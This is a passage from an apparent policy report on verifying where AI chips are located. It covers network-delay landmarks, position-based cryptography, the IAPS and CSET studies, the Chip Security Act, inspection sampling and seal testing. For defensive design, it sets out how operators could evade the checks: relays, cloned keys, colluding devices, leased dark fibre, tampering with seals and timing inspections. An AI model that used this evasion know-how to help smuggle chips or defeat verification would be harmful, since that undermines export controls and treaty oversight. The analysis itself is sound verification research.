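### Intersecting the circles

The delay to one landmark places the device within a circle on the map, and each further landmark can narrow the area. Suppose landmarks P and Q are 1,500 kilometres apart. The device answers P in 10 milliseconds and Q in 8, so it is within 1,000 kilometres of P and 800 of Q. It must therefore be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped region about 300 kilometres wide and 990 long.

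If the circles don't overlap at all, no single device could have given both answers. With landmarks a distance *D* apart and round trips of *t*₁ and *t*₂, this happens when

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < 2*D* / *v*

London and Tokyo are about 9,500 kilometres apart, so a signal in optical fibre needs about 95 milliseconds for the round trip. If a single device answers landmarks in both cities, its two response times must add up to at least that much. If both landmarks challenge module M at the same moment and each receives a valid answer in 10 milliseconds, two devices hold M's key.

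This exposes only careless operators, because a careful one can keep the clone from answering the verifier or delay its answers until the circles overlap. The verifier therefore still needs the counters and changing keys described earlier.

### Why a relay can't make an answer faster

Nobody can sign a nonce before it reaches the key, so the messages have to travel from the landmark to the device that holds the key and back, however the operator forwards them. A relay can lengthen the route or delay a message, but it can't make the route shorter than a straight line each way.

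Ordinary networks also add delay, which makes the circles larger than they need to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York. The cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart, but the message travelled 11,050 kilometres by way of Stockholm and Munich. Even if the message never had to wait along the way, this detour would make the distance limit 47% too large.

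Some connections are so slow that their delay can't narrow down a chip's location. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At 100 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, a delay of 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres, which is enough to reach any place on Earth.

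A verifier might try to correct for these delays by measuring how fast messages usually travel between landmarks. But an operator can beat the usual speed by leasing dark fibre, which is unused cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland. The table shows the greatest distance a 10-millisecond round trip allows at three assumed speeds. The figure for the usual speed is illustrative.

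| Assumed speed | Greatest distance | What could beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual network speed, 100 km per millisecond | 500 km | A private fibre line |
| Light in fibre, 200 km per millisecond | 1,000 km | A radio or laser link |
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond | 1,500 km | Nothing |

The test in the last row is the only one that works against every operator, but it also rejects more honest devices than any other. IAPS tried it on real network delays and thinks devices close to a landmark might fail more than half the time.

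### What the check proves about a module

A passed check locates the device that holds the key. If that device is an external module, the accelerator could be somewhere else. Suppose the module is registered at a data centre 50 kilometres from a landmark, and the limit is 200 kilometres from that landmark.

| Where the devices are | Result of timing M |
|---|---|
| M and A are both at the data centre | Passes, correctly |
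| M is 1,000 km away across a border, and equipment at the data centre forwards its answers | Fails, because the answers take at least 8.5 milliseconds too long if they travel by fibre |
| M is at the data centre, and the operator forwards its answers to an accelerator across the border | Passes, wrongly |
| M and A are in different buildings on the same campus | Passes, wrongly |

The figure of 8.5 milliseconds applies if M's messages go through the data centre. The round trip over 1,000 kilometres of fibre each way takes 10 milliseconds, and the link to the landmark takes another 0.5. The total of 10.5 milliseconds is 8.5 more than the 2-millisecond limit.

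If A has a key, the verifier can close the gap in the third row. The landmark sends its nonce to M, which passes it to A. A signs the nonce and returns it to M, which adds its own signature. If A were 1,000 kilometres from M, the answer would take 10 milliseconds longer. The response time of A's firmware may vary by several microseconds, which is too much for timing within a rack but changes the distance estimate here by less than a kilometre. The operator could still leave A in place to answer and send the licences to another accelerator, so A and M also need a pair key.

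Network delay checks cannot detect a relay within a campus. A kilometre of fibre adds 10 microseconds to a round trip, and ordinary network delay can change by far more than that from one message to the next. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so an undeclared hall across the road from the declared one would pass.

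### Colluding devices that share a key

If the operator has copied M's key, it can put one copy near each landmark and delay every answer by a chosen amount. The circles will then meet wherever the operator likes, even where there is no device. An obvious fix is to make the landmarks' challenges depend on each other, so that only a device at the right place receives all the parts in time to answer.

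Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that no such repair works in the standard model, which puts no special limit on what attackers can store. In the simplest case, the device is supposed to be midway between two landmarks, L1 and L2, that are 2,000 kilometres apart.

1. L1 and L2 each send half of a challenge at the same moment. Both halves reach the midpoint after 5 milliseconds. A device there would combine them, and its answer would reach both landmarks at 10 milliseconds.
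2. The operator has no device at the midpoint. It puts colluder C1 500 kilometres from L1, and C2 500 kilometres from L2, both on the line between the landmarks. Each receives the nearer landmark's half after 2.5 milliseconds, keeps a copy and sends another to its partner.
3. The copies cross the 1,000 kilometres between the colluders and arrive at 7.5 milliseconds. Each colluder now has both halves and works out the same answer that the missing device would have given.
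4. C1 answers L1 and C2 answers L2. Both answers arrive at 10 milliseconds, exactly on time.

More rounds or more complicated calculations don't help, because each colluder can always do what the absent device would have done. The proof covers any number of landmarks if there is a colluder for each one. It holds even if the colluders can't break any encryption.

The result assumes that the colluders know every secret the device would use, can copy and forward everything they receive, and have equipment at least as fast as the honest device. Each known way around the result removes one of these assumptions or adds a new limit.

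| Way round | Why it helps | Difficulty for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A key that nobody can copy | Only one device can answer | Depends on tamper protection |
| More random data than colluders can store | They can't keep or forward enough of it to calculate the answer | The landmarks need very fast links to the device |
| Hidden landmarks | Colluders don't know where to stand | They may work out the positions by trying repeatedly and seeing which attempts pass |
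| Quantum signals | Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a colluder can't both keep it and forward it | Needs special equipment, and colluders who share enough entangled particles can still cheat |

Chandran and colleagues built the storage-limited version and proved it secure. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2011) showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that attackers who share enough entanglement, a quantum link prepared in advance, can defeat any scheme of this kind that uses quantum signals.

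For a module, the practical choice is to rely on a key that hasn't been copied. As long as M's key exists only inside M, the operator can't have two devices that both answer as M, so every circle contains M. A location check therefore adds to tamper protection but can't replace it.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, raise the same concern about accelerators, whose owners may be able to extract the keys. They propose identifying each GPU by physical differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. The fingerprint would also have to be hard to imitate, because an operator who could record it and reproduce it elsewhere could, like the colluders, fake a GPU's location.

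### The IAPS proposal

IAPS proposes using landmarks to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. This is easier than locating a chip that could be anywhere, because the verifier only has to clear chips that respond quickly enough and investigate the rest. An operator who adds delay therefore makes its own chip look suspicious.

IAPS's example has a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip, with the nearest landmark in Osaka.

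| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip resold to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 milliseconds | 24.24 milliseconds |
| Greatest distance by fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Conclusion | Not in China | Could be in China, so investigate |

The example uses one-way times, which require trustworthy clocks at both ends. IAPS notes that the scheme can rely on the landmark's clock alone, which means timing the round trip.

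The margin in the example is thin if the attacker is a state. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, and a perfectly straight radio or laser link could cover that in 4.53 milliseconds, slightly less than the honest chip in Tokyo took. IAPS thinks converting signals between fibre and radio might use up the time gained by such a link. In this example, the conversion would have to fit within 0.13 milliseconds to match the Tokyo chip's time. If the verifier instead assumed the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's circle would grow to 1,400 kilometres and include Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

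IAPS thinks several dozen landmark servers would be enough for the whole world, most of them near restricted countries. It estimates that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, consistent with IAPS's overall estimate of less than $1 million. Each chip also needs its own protected key, which IAPS thinks existing security modules on Nvidia and AMD chips could hold after a firmware update.

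The alternatives to measuring network delay are more precise but less secure. GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes its signals, and reception inside a data centre is poor. Methods based on internet addresses or nearby phone masts are also easy to deceive.

The landmarks are a weak point. In one study that IAPS cites, falsifying the times from a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. A landmark close to the example operator's data centre would give the best accuracy, but it might be in the operator's own country, where the state could tamper with it. A treaty verifier would need to guard that landmark as carefully as its own inspection equipment.

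IAPS expects its scheme to deter companies that fear being caught, and probably better-funded covert evaders too. It doesn't expect the scheme to stop every determined state.

### CSET's comparison with inspections

The CSET report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared location checks with other ways of catching smugglers. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings. By one estimate, over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though Feldgoise stresses that such figures are uncertain because researchers only know about detected smuggling.

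Feldgoise and colleagues assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network data or timing. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still calls timing's limitations serious and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

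The comparison favours timing partly because CSET asked about smuggled chips, which are usually in the wrong country, and a check accurate to tens of kilometres can reveal that. An external module that has been disconnected from its accelerator may still be in the right place, so someone has to inspect the cable to detect the separation.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

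The bill doesn't require companies to prove location by network delay. The Commerce Department decides which checks to require, and its options include on-site audits, statements from companies and ping-based checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can bring the chips back for the day.

As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote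 on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the act among three export control bills in the House's final version and reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

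Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia was more optimistic in private. His account, which is the basis of the ynet report mentioned at the start, comes from an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on November 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

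Foster's claim is narrower than ynet's version. He describes Nvidia saying that it could build what the act requires, not that it can already track its chips. He also has an interest in the act's success, just as the association has an interest in avoiding its costs.

"Untested" has since become a less accurate description because of Nvidia's own work. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026). Voltgrid News reports that the software covers 100,000 GPUs, the same number as the example operator has, and that Nvidia plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. Coverage on that scale suggests that the checks are practical with cooperative customers, but it doesn't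 show how well they would work against an operator who holds the chips and wants to deceive Nvidia.

Other critics doubt the value of the information. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore would have the same location whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, responds to a different concern, arguing that ping-based checks protect privacy and would let the United States export more chips safely. The Singapore objection also applies to a treaty, since a module's location doesn't reveal what work its accelerator does.

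Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill than the act in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If a chip could not run without a licence, it would be a gated accelerator, and a late answer could stop it instead of only starting an investigation.

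## Inspecting installed pairs and judging alarms

Timing can show roughly where module M is, but not which accelerator its cable leads to. An inspector has to open the server to find that out. The example operator has 100,000 pairs, so inspectors can check only a sample, and the verifier has to interpret any alarms the modules raise between visits.

### What an inspector checks

For each selected pair, the inspector:

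1. Reads the identities of M and A with the verifier's own equipment and compares them with the register.
2. Examines the seals and M's casing for damage, repair or forgery.
3. Follows the cable from M to A and looks for anything else on it, such as an adapter or a second cable.
4. Connects a reader directly to M, has the pair answer a fresh challenge, and compares the shortest reply time with the one recorded at pairing.
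5. Reads M's message count and digest and compares them with the verifier's records.

Each check can catch attacks that another misses. An operator can switch off a relay as soon as an inspector arrives so that the pair answers normally, but the extra equipment is still there. A clone needs no extra equipment, so the inspector has to rely on checking the casing and the digest.

Each side has reasons to distrust the inspector's reader. The operator may fear that it copies secrets and want to examine it first, but examining it gives the operator a chance to alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this problem in nuclear inspections and calls it unsolved. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes that warhead inspectors supply several identical copies of their equipment.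 The host may take apart all but two, and the inspectors use those two interchangeably.

The operator may also insist that only its own staff touch the hardware. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, warn that when inspectors can only watch, staff may leave a seal partly open or swap it for another. They suggest, among other precautions, that inspectors keep the used parts.

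### How many pairs to check

Let *f* be the share of pairs that are bad, meaning that they would fail at least one of the checks. A randomly chosen pair is good with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chosen pairs are all good with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad pair is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

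| Bad pairs in the example fleet | Share of the fleet | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 2,048 | About 2% | 145 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

At ten minutes per pair, 298 checks take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500. The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad pairs and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Inspectors also have to finish the checks before a violation ends. DeepSeek used its 2,048 accelerators for 56 days, so catching misuse on that scale in time would take 145 checks every 56 days, or fewer than three a day.

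Sampling is a poor way to find a few bad pairs. If only one of the 100,000 pairs were bad, inspectors would have to check 95,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The formula also makes four assumptions:

- The operator can't predict or influence which pairs the inspectors choose.
- A bad pair is still bad when the inspector reaches it.
- The inspector recognises every bad pair. If inspectors recognise only half of them, finding a 1% violation takes 598 checks.
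- Inspectors can reach every pair, and every accelerator on the site is on the register.

Advance notice violates the second assumption. Suppose 1,000 modules are serving hidden accelerators, and a technician needs five minutes to put one back. Twenty technicians could restore 120 in half an hour and all 1,000 in just over four hours. With half an hour's notice, 298 checks would still have a 93% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 880, but a day's notice would leave enough time to restore every module, so the checks would find nothing.

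Seeing the list of chosen pairs in advance would help the operator even more. A sample of 298 contains only about three of the 1,000 bad pairs, and one technician could restore those in 15 minutes. Inspectors should therefore name each pair only when they are standing next to it.

The last assumption fails if the operator can keep inspectors out of a room that holds 1% of the fleet, perhaps by saying it contains a customer's secrets. The operator can then put all 1,000 bad pairs there, and no number of checks elsewhere will find them. The verifier should draw its sample from the register and count any pair the operator won't show as a failed check.

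A sample drawn from the register can't include an accelerator that isn't on it, so inspectors also need to pick rack positions in the building at random and check that each accelerator they find is registered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect such a register to be hard to start, because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips should be easier to register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

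### Lessons from tagging weapons

Arms control researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) proposed giving a state one tag for each missile or tank a treaty allowed. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged weapons. Inspectors no longer have to count everything at once, because a single untagged weapon is evidence of a violation.

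The benefit depends on tags that nobody can copy. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) gives the example of a state that is allowed 20,000 tanks, spread over 50 sites, and secretly adds 10% more. If the tags are painted numbers, the state can repeat them at different sites. Inspectors who visit two random sites a week and read a tenth of the tanks there would need about a year for an even chance of seeing the same number twice. If nobody can copy the tags, checking 40 tanks at one site gives a 98% chance of finding an untagged one. A printed serial number on an accelerator is like a painted number on a tank, so inspectors should also check a key or a physical fingerprint.

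Fetter and Garwin required tags to resist three of the attacks on modules. A state must not be able to counterfeit a tag (cloning), have a valid tag elsewhere respond in place of a missing one (a relay), or move a tag to another weapon unnoticed (swapping). They thought an inspector with direct access to the tag could easily rule out a relay. For remote readings, they suggested including coded location and time information in the tag's response.

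An arms control tag can be removable, as long as removing it leaves obvious signs, but it has to be on a part that the weapon needs. A tag on a tank's fender is little use, because the crew could move the fender from tank to tank and get each one past the inspectors. A tag on the turret is better, because a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks. The equivalent part of an AI accelerator is the circuit board that carries the chip and its memory. A seal on the server's lid is more like a tag on the fender, because the lid could be moved to another server.

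If an accelerator has no key, inspectors could identify it by a pattern too complex to reproduce. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed a tag made of glitter paint over a serial number. A camera records its reflections under light from several angles. Reading such tags is slow, so Fetter and Garwin proposed checking serial numbers on many weapons and examining the patterns on only a few. On an accelerator, the pattern would also have to survive years of heat.

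For short-notice inspections, they advise closing the site or halting its work until the inspectors have finished. A data centre could keep running, but nobody should open a server or move equipment in the meantime.

### How well seals hold up

Between visits, the verifier has to rely on seals and cameras. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, uses both to reduce the number of inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency can conclude that its last count of some nuclear material is still accurate if the seals and cameras indicate that nobody has had access to it. This only works if the seals are hard to defeat, and many are not.

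*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarised attacks by a Los Alamos National Laboratory team on 244 seal designs, about 19% of which play a role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 12 minutes to devise and 43 seconds to carry out at the seal, using $5 worth of tools and supplies. More expensive and more advanced seals took hardly any longer to defeat.

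At 43 seconds each, breaking 10,000 seals would take about 119 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts. If these figures are a guide, the cameras and inspectors, more than the seals, would create most of the difficulty that Petrie and Aarne expected in breaking so many seals unnoticed.

However, the results don't show how often real inspectors would miss an attack. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, classify attacks by how thorough an inspection they can survive. Of 289 successful attacks on 198 designs, the team knew of no way to detect about 15%. A careful enough examination might have revealed the others. They add that sponsors rarely pay for rigorous blind tests of inspectors.

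The tests are also about 20 years old, and the IAEA has since adopted a new seal. The traditional copper and brass seal, in use since the 1960s, has its identifying marks on the inside. The new one has a unique pattern on its surface, which an inspector can verify on the spot with a special reader, according to the IAEA's *small device big effect*. That would suit a data centre, where an inspector needs to know at once whether a pair has passed.

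Johnston, Warner and colleagues think a basic weakness of ordinary seals is that they have to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects them, and an attacker can hide the evidence or replace the seal with a copy. They propose "anti-evidence" seals, which start with a secret and erase it when someone opens them. Their prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, shows the time of opening and a matching code that only the verifier can predict.

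A tamper-responsive module already erases its keys when it detects tampering. A designer could extend this protection to the link by running a loop of optical fibre from the module around the cable and the accelerator's board. The module would erase the pair key if someone cut the loop. Fetter and Garwin describe a similar fibre mesh for missile canisters. However, a technician who accidentally damaged the fibre would force a new pairing.

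### Telling faults from evasion

Many innocent faults look like attacks, which gives an evader a ready excuse.

| Alarm | Innocent cause | Possible evasion | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed heartbeat | Loose cable or repair | M is serving another accelerator | Check the seals, and whether the operator announced a repair beforehand |
| Slow replies | Busy machine | Relay | Compare the shortest reply times, which a relay raises for as long as it is in use |
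| Failed authentication | Memory error | Wrong accelerator or a clone | Repeat the challenge with an inspector present |
| Lower link speed | Worn connector | Interposer | Fit the verifier's own cable and keep the old one |

Suppose each honest pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm each day. This rate is assumed because nobody has yet run such modules at scale. The example operator's 100,000 pairs would then raise ten false alarms a day. If the operator has put relays on ten pairs, and each relay causes an alarm once every ten days on average, that adds one real alarm a day. The table shows how much the false-alarm rate matters if each alarm takes half an hour to investigate.

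| False alarms per pair per day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of investigation a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 101 | 50.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 11 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

One inspector could look into every alarm at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would require six or seven. Those inspectors would find an innocent cause 99% of the time and might stop looking carefully.

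Monthly totals can reveal evasion that daily counts would miss. If evasion adds three alarms a day to the usual ten, a count of 13 looks like ordinary variation. Over 30 days, however, honest pairs should raise about 300 alarms, and if faults are independent, the total would reach 350 only about once in 30 years. With three extra alarms a day, the expected total is 390, and the chance of reaching 350 is about 98%. Faults are not independent when a power failure affects a whole hall, so the verifier should count such a failure as one event.

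An operator could hide tampering by causing extra faults from the beginning, so that a high fault rate seems normal. Fetter and Garwin warned that a state might deliberately raise the false-alarm rate before moving illegal weapons. Johnston and Garcia compare this tactic to burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop coming. The verifier should measure the normal fault rate in its own tests before deployment, and investigate if the operator's rate is higher.

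Some of an operator's excuses for alarms are easy to check against known fault rates. Baker and colleagues cite one study that found at most one soft memory error per billion hours of device operation, and another that found at most 30. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 modules would have only about 26 such errors a year, so an operator couldn't plausibly blame soft errors for daily alarms.

Other alarms will remain unexplained. Johnston and Garcia consider a false accusation about as harmful as a missed attack in most uses of seals, but less harmful if the suspect item is cheap to discard. A $5,000 module may be cheap enough to replace without accusing the operator of anything. If one false alarm in ten stayed unexplained, replacing those modules would cost about $1.8 million a year, plus the work of pairing the new ones.

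### Graded responses

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from requests for clarification to pauses and partial penalties. Applied to the example operator, they might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One alarm | The verifier repeats the challenge, and the operator has a day to explain |
| No convincing explanation, or a second alarm from the same pair within a year | An inspector examines the pair and keeps any suspect parts |
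| More than 350 alarms in 30 days, or one bad pair | Inspectors check more pairs in the affected halls and interview staff |
| Several bad pairs | Inspectors get wider access, and the affected accelerators stop during the investigation |
| Confirmed evasion | The penalties in the agreement apply |

Honest faults alone would cause about 65 pairs to raise a second alarm within a year, so the response to a second alarm has to be routine. A pause is much more serious, since stopping the whole fleet would cost the operator about $1.6 million a day in lost value, not counting lost business.

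Baker and colleagues also point to arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission where experts from both sides can settle ambiguities. They suggest partial penalties to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, deniable ones.

The agreement also needs a rule for refused inspections. Fetter and Garwin thought inspectors would probably never find an untagged missile, because a guilty state would make excuses to delay or refuse the visit. But they worried that the world might accept only an untagged missile as proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest making a refusal to cooperate a violation itself. Long delays should also count as violations, since a few hours may be enough to restore every pair.

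### Testing before deployment

Sampling and alarm thresholds both depend on how often inspectors recognise tampering and how often honest pairs fail. A red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses, can help to measure the former. Johnston's advice, together with Johnston and Garcia's, suggests these rules for the tests:

- The testers have no stake in the design, and their findings reach the decision-makers unedited.
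- They know the full design, as a state evader probably would, and may use any method. They try simple attacks first.
- They have enough hardware to destroy some of it. Johnston and Garcia's team often received a single seal and had to return it undamaged. A hundred pairs would cost $3.5 million, a tenth of a percent of the fleet's price.
- They attack the whole system, including repairs, spare parts, the register and the inspectors' equipment.
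- For each attack, they report the skills and inside information it needed, the time and cost of developing it, and the cost of repeating it.
- They test again after every change, because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

Johnston would reject any report that finds no vulnerabilities and objects to treating an assessment as a test that a product can pass. The parties still have to decide whether to deploy the design, so they should agree on measurable limits beforehand. For example, they could require that repeating the cheapest attack cost more than acquiring and hiding an unregistered accelerator.

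Inspectors also need to be tested in a blind trial, in which the red team tampers with some pairs and leaves others alone. The sampling formula gives the size of the trial. If inspectors catch all 59 tampered pairs, for example, the verifier can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar attacks. Ordinary inspectors should take part, because Johnston and Garcia found that managers often send their best people to such trials, where the inspectors are unusually alert and don't follow their normal routine.

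A separate trial with honest pairs can measure the false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per pair per day, 1,000 pairs would have to run for 30 days without a false alarm. If the true rate is close to that limit, the trial will have to be longer.

The red team should start while the design can still change. The US laboratory PNNL (2010) describes how the IAEA got a better adhesive seal by involving attackers throughout its development, though this adds cost and delay. Once the design seems ready, the parties could also offer a public prize for defeating it, as Fetter and Garwin suggested for tags.
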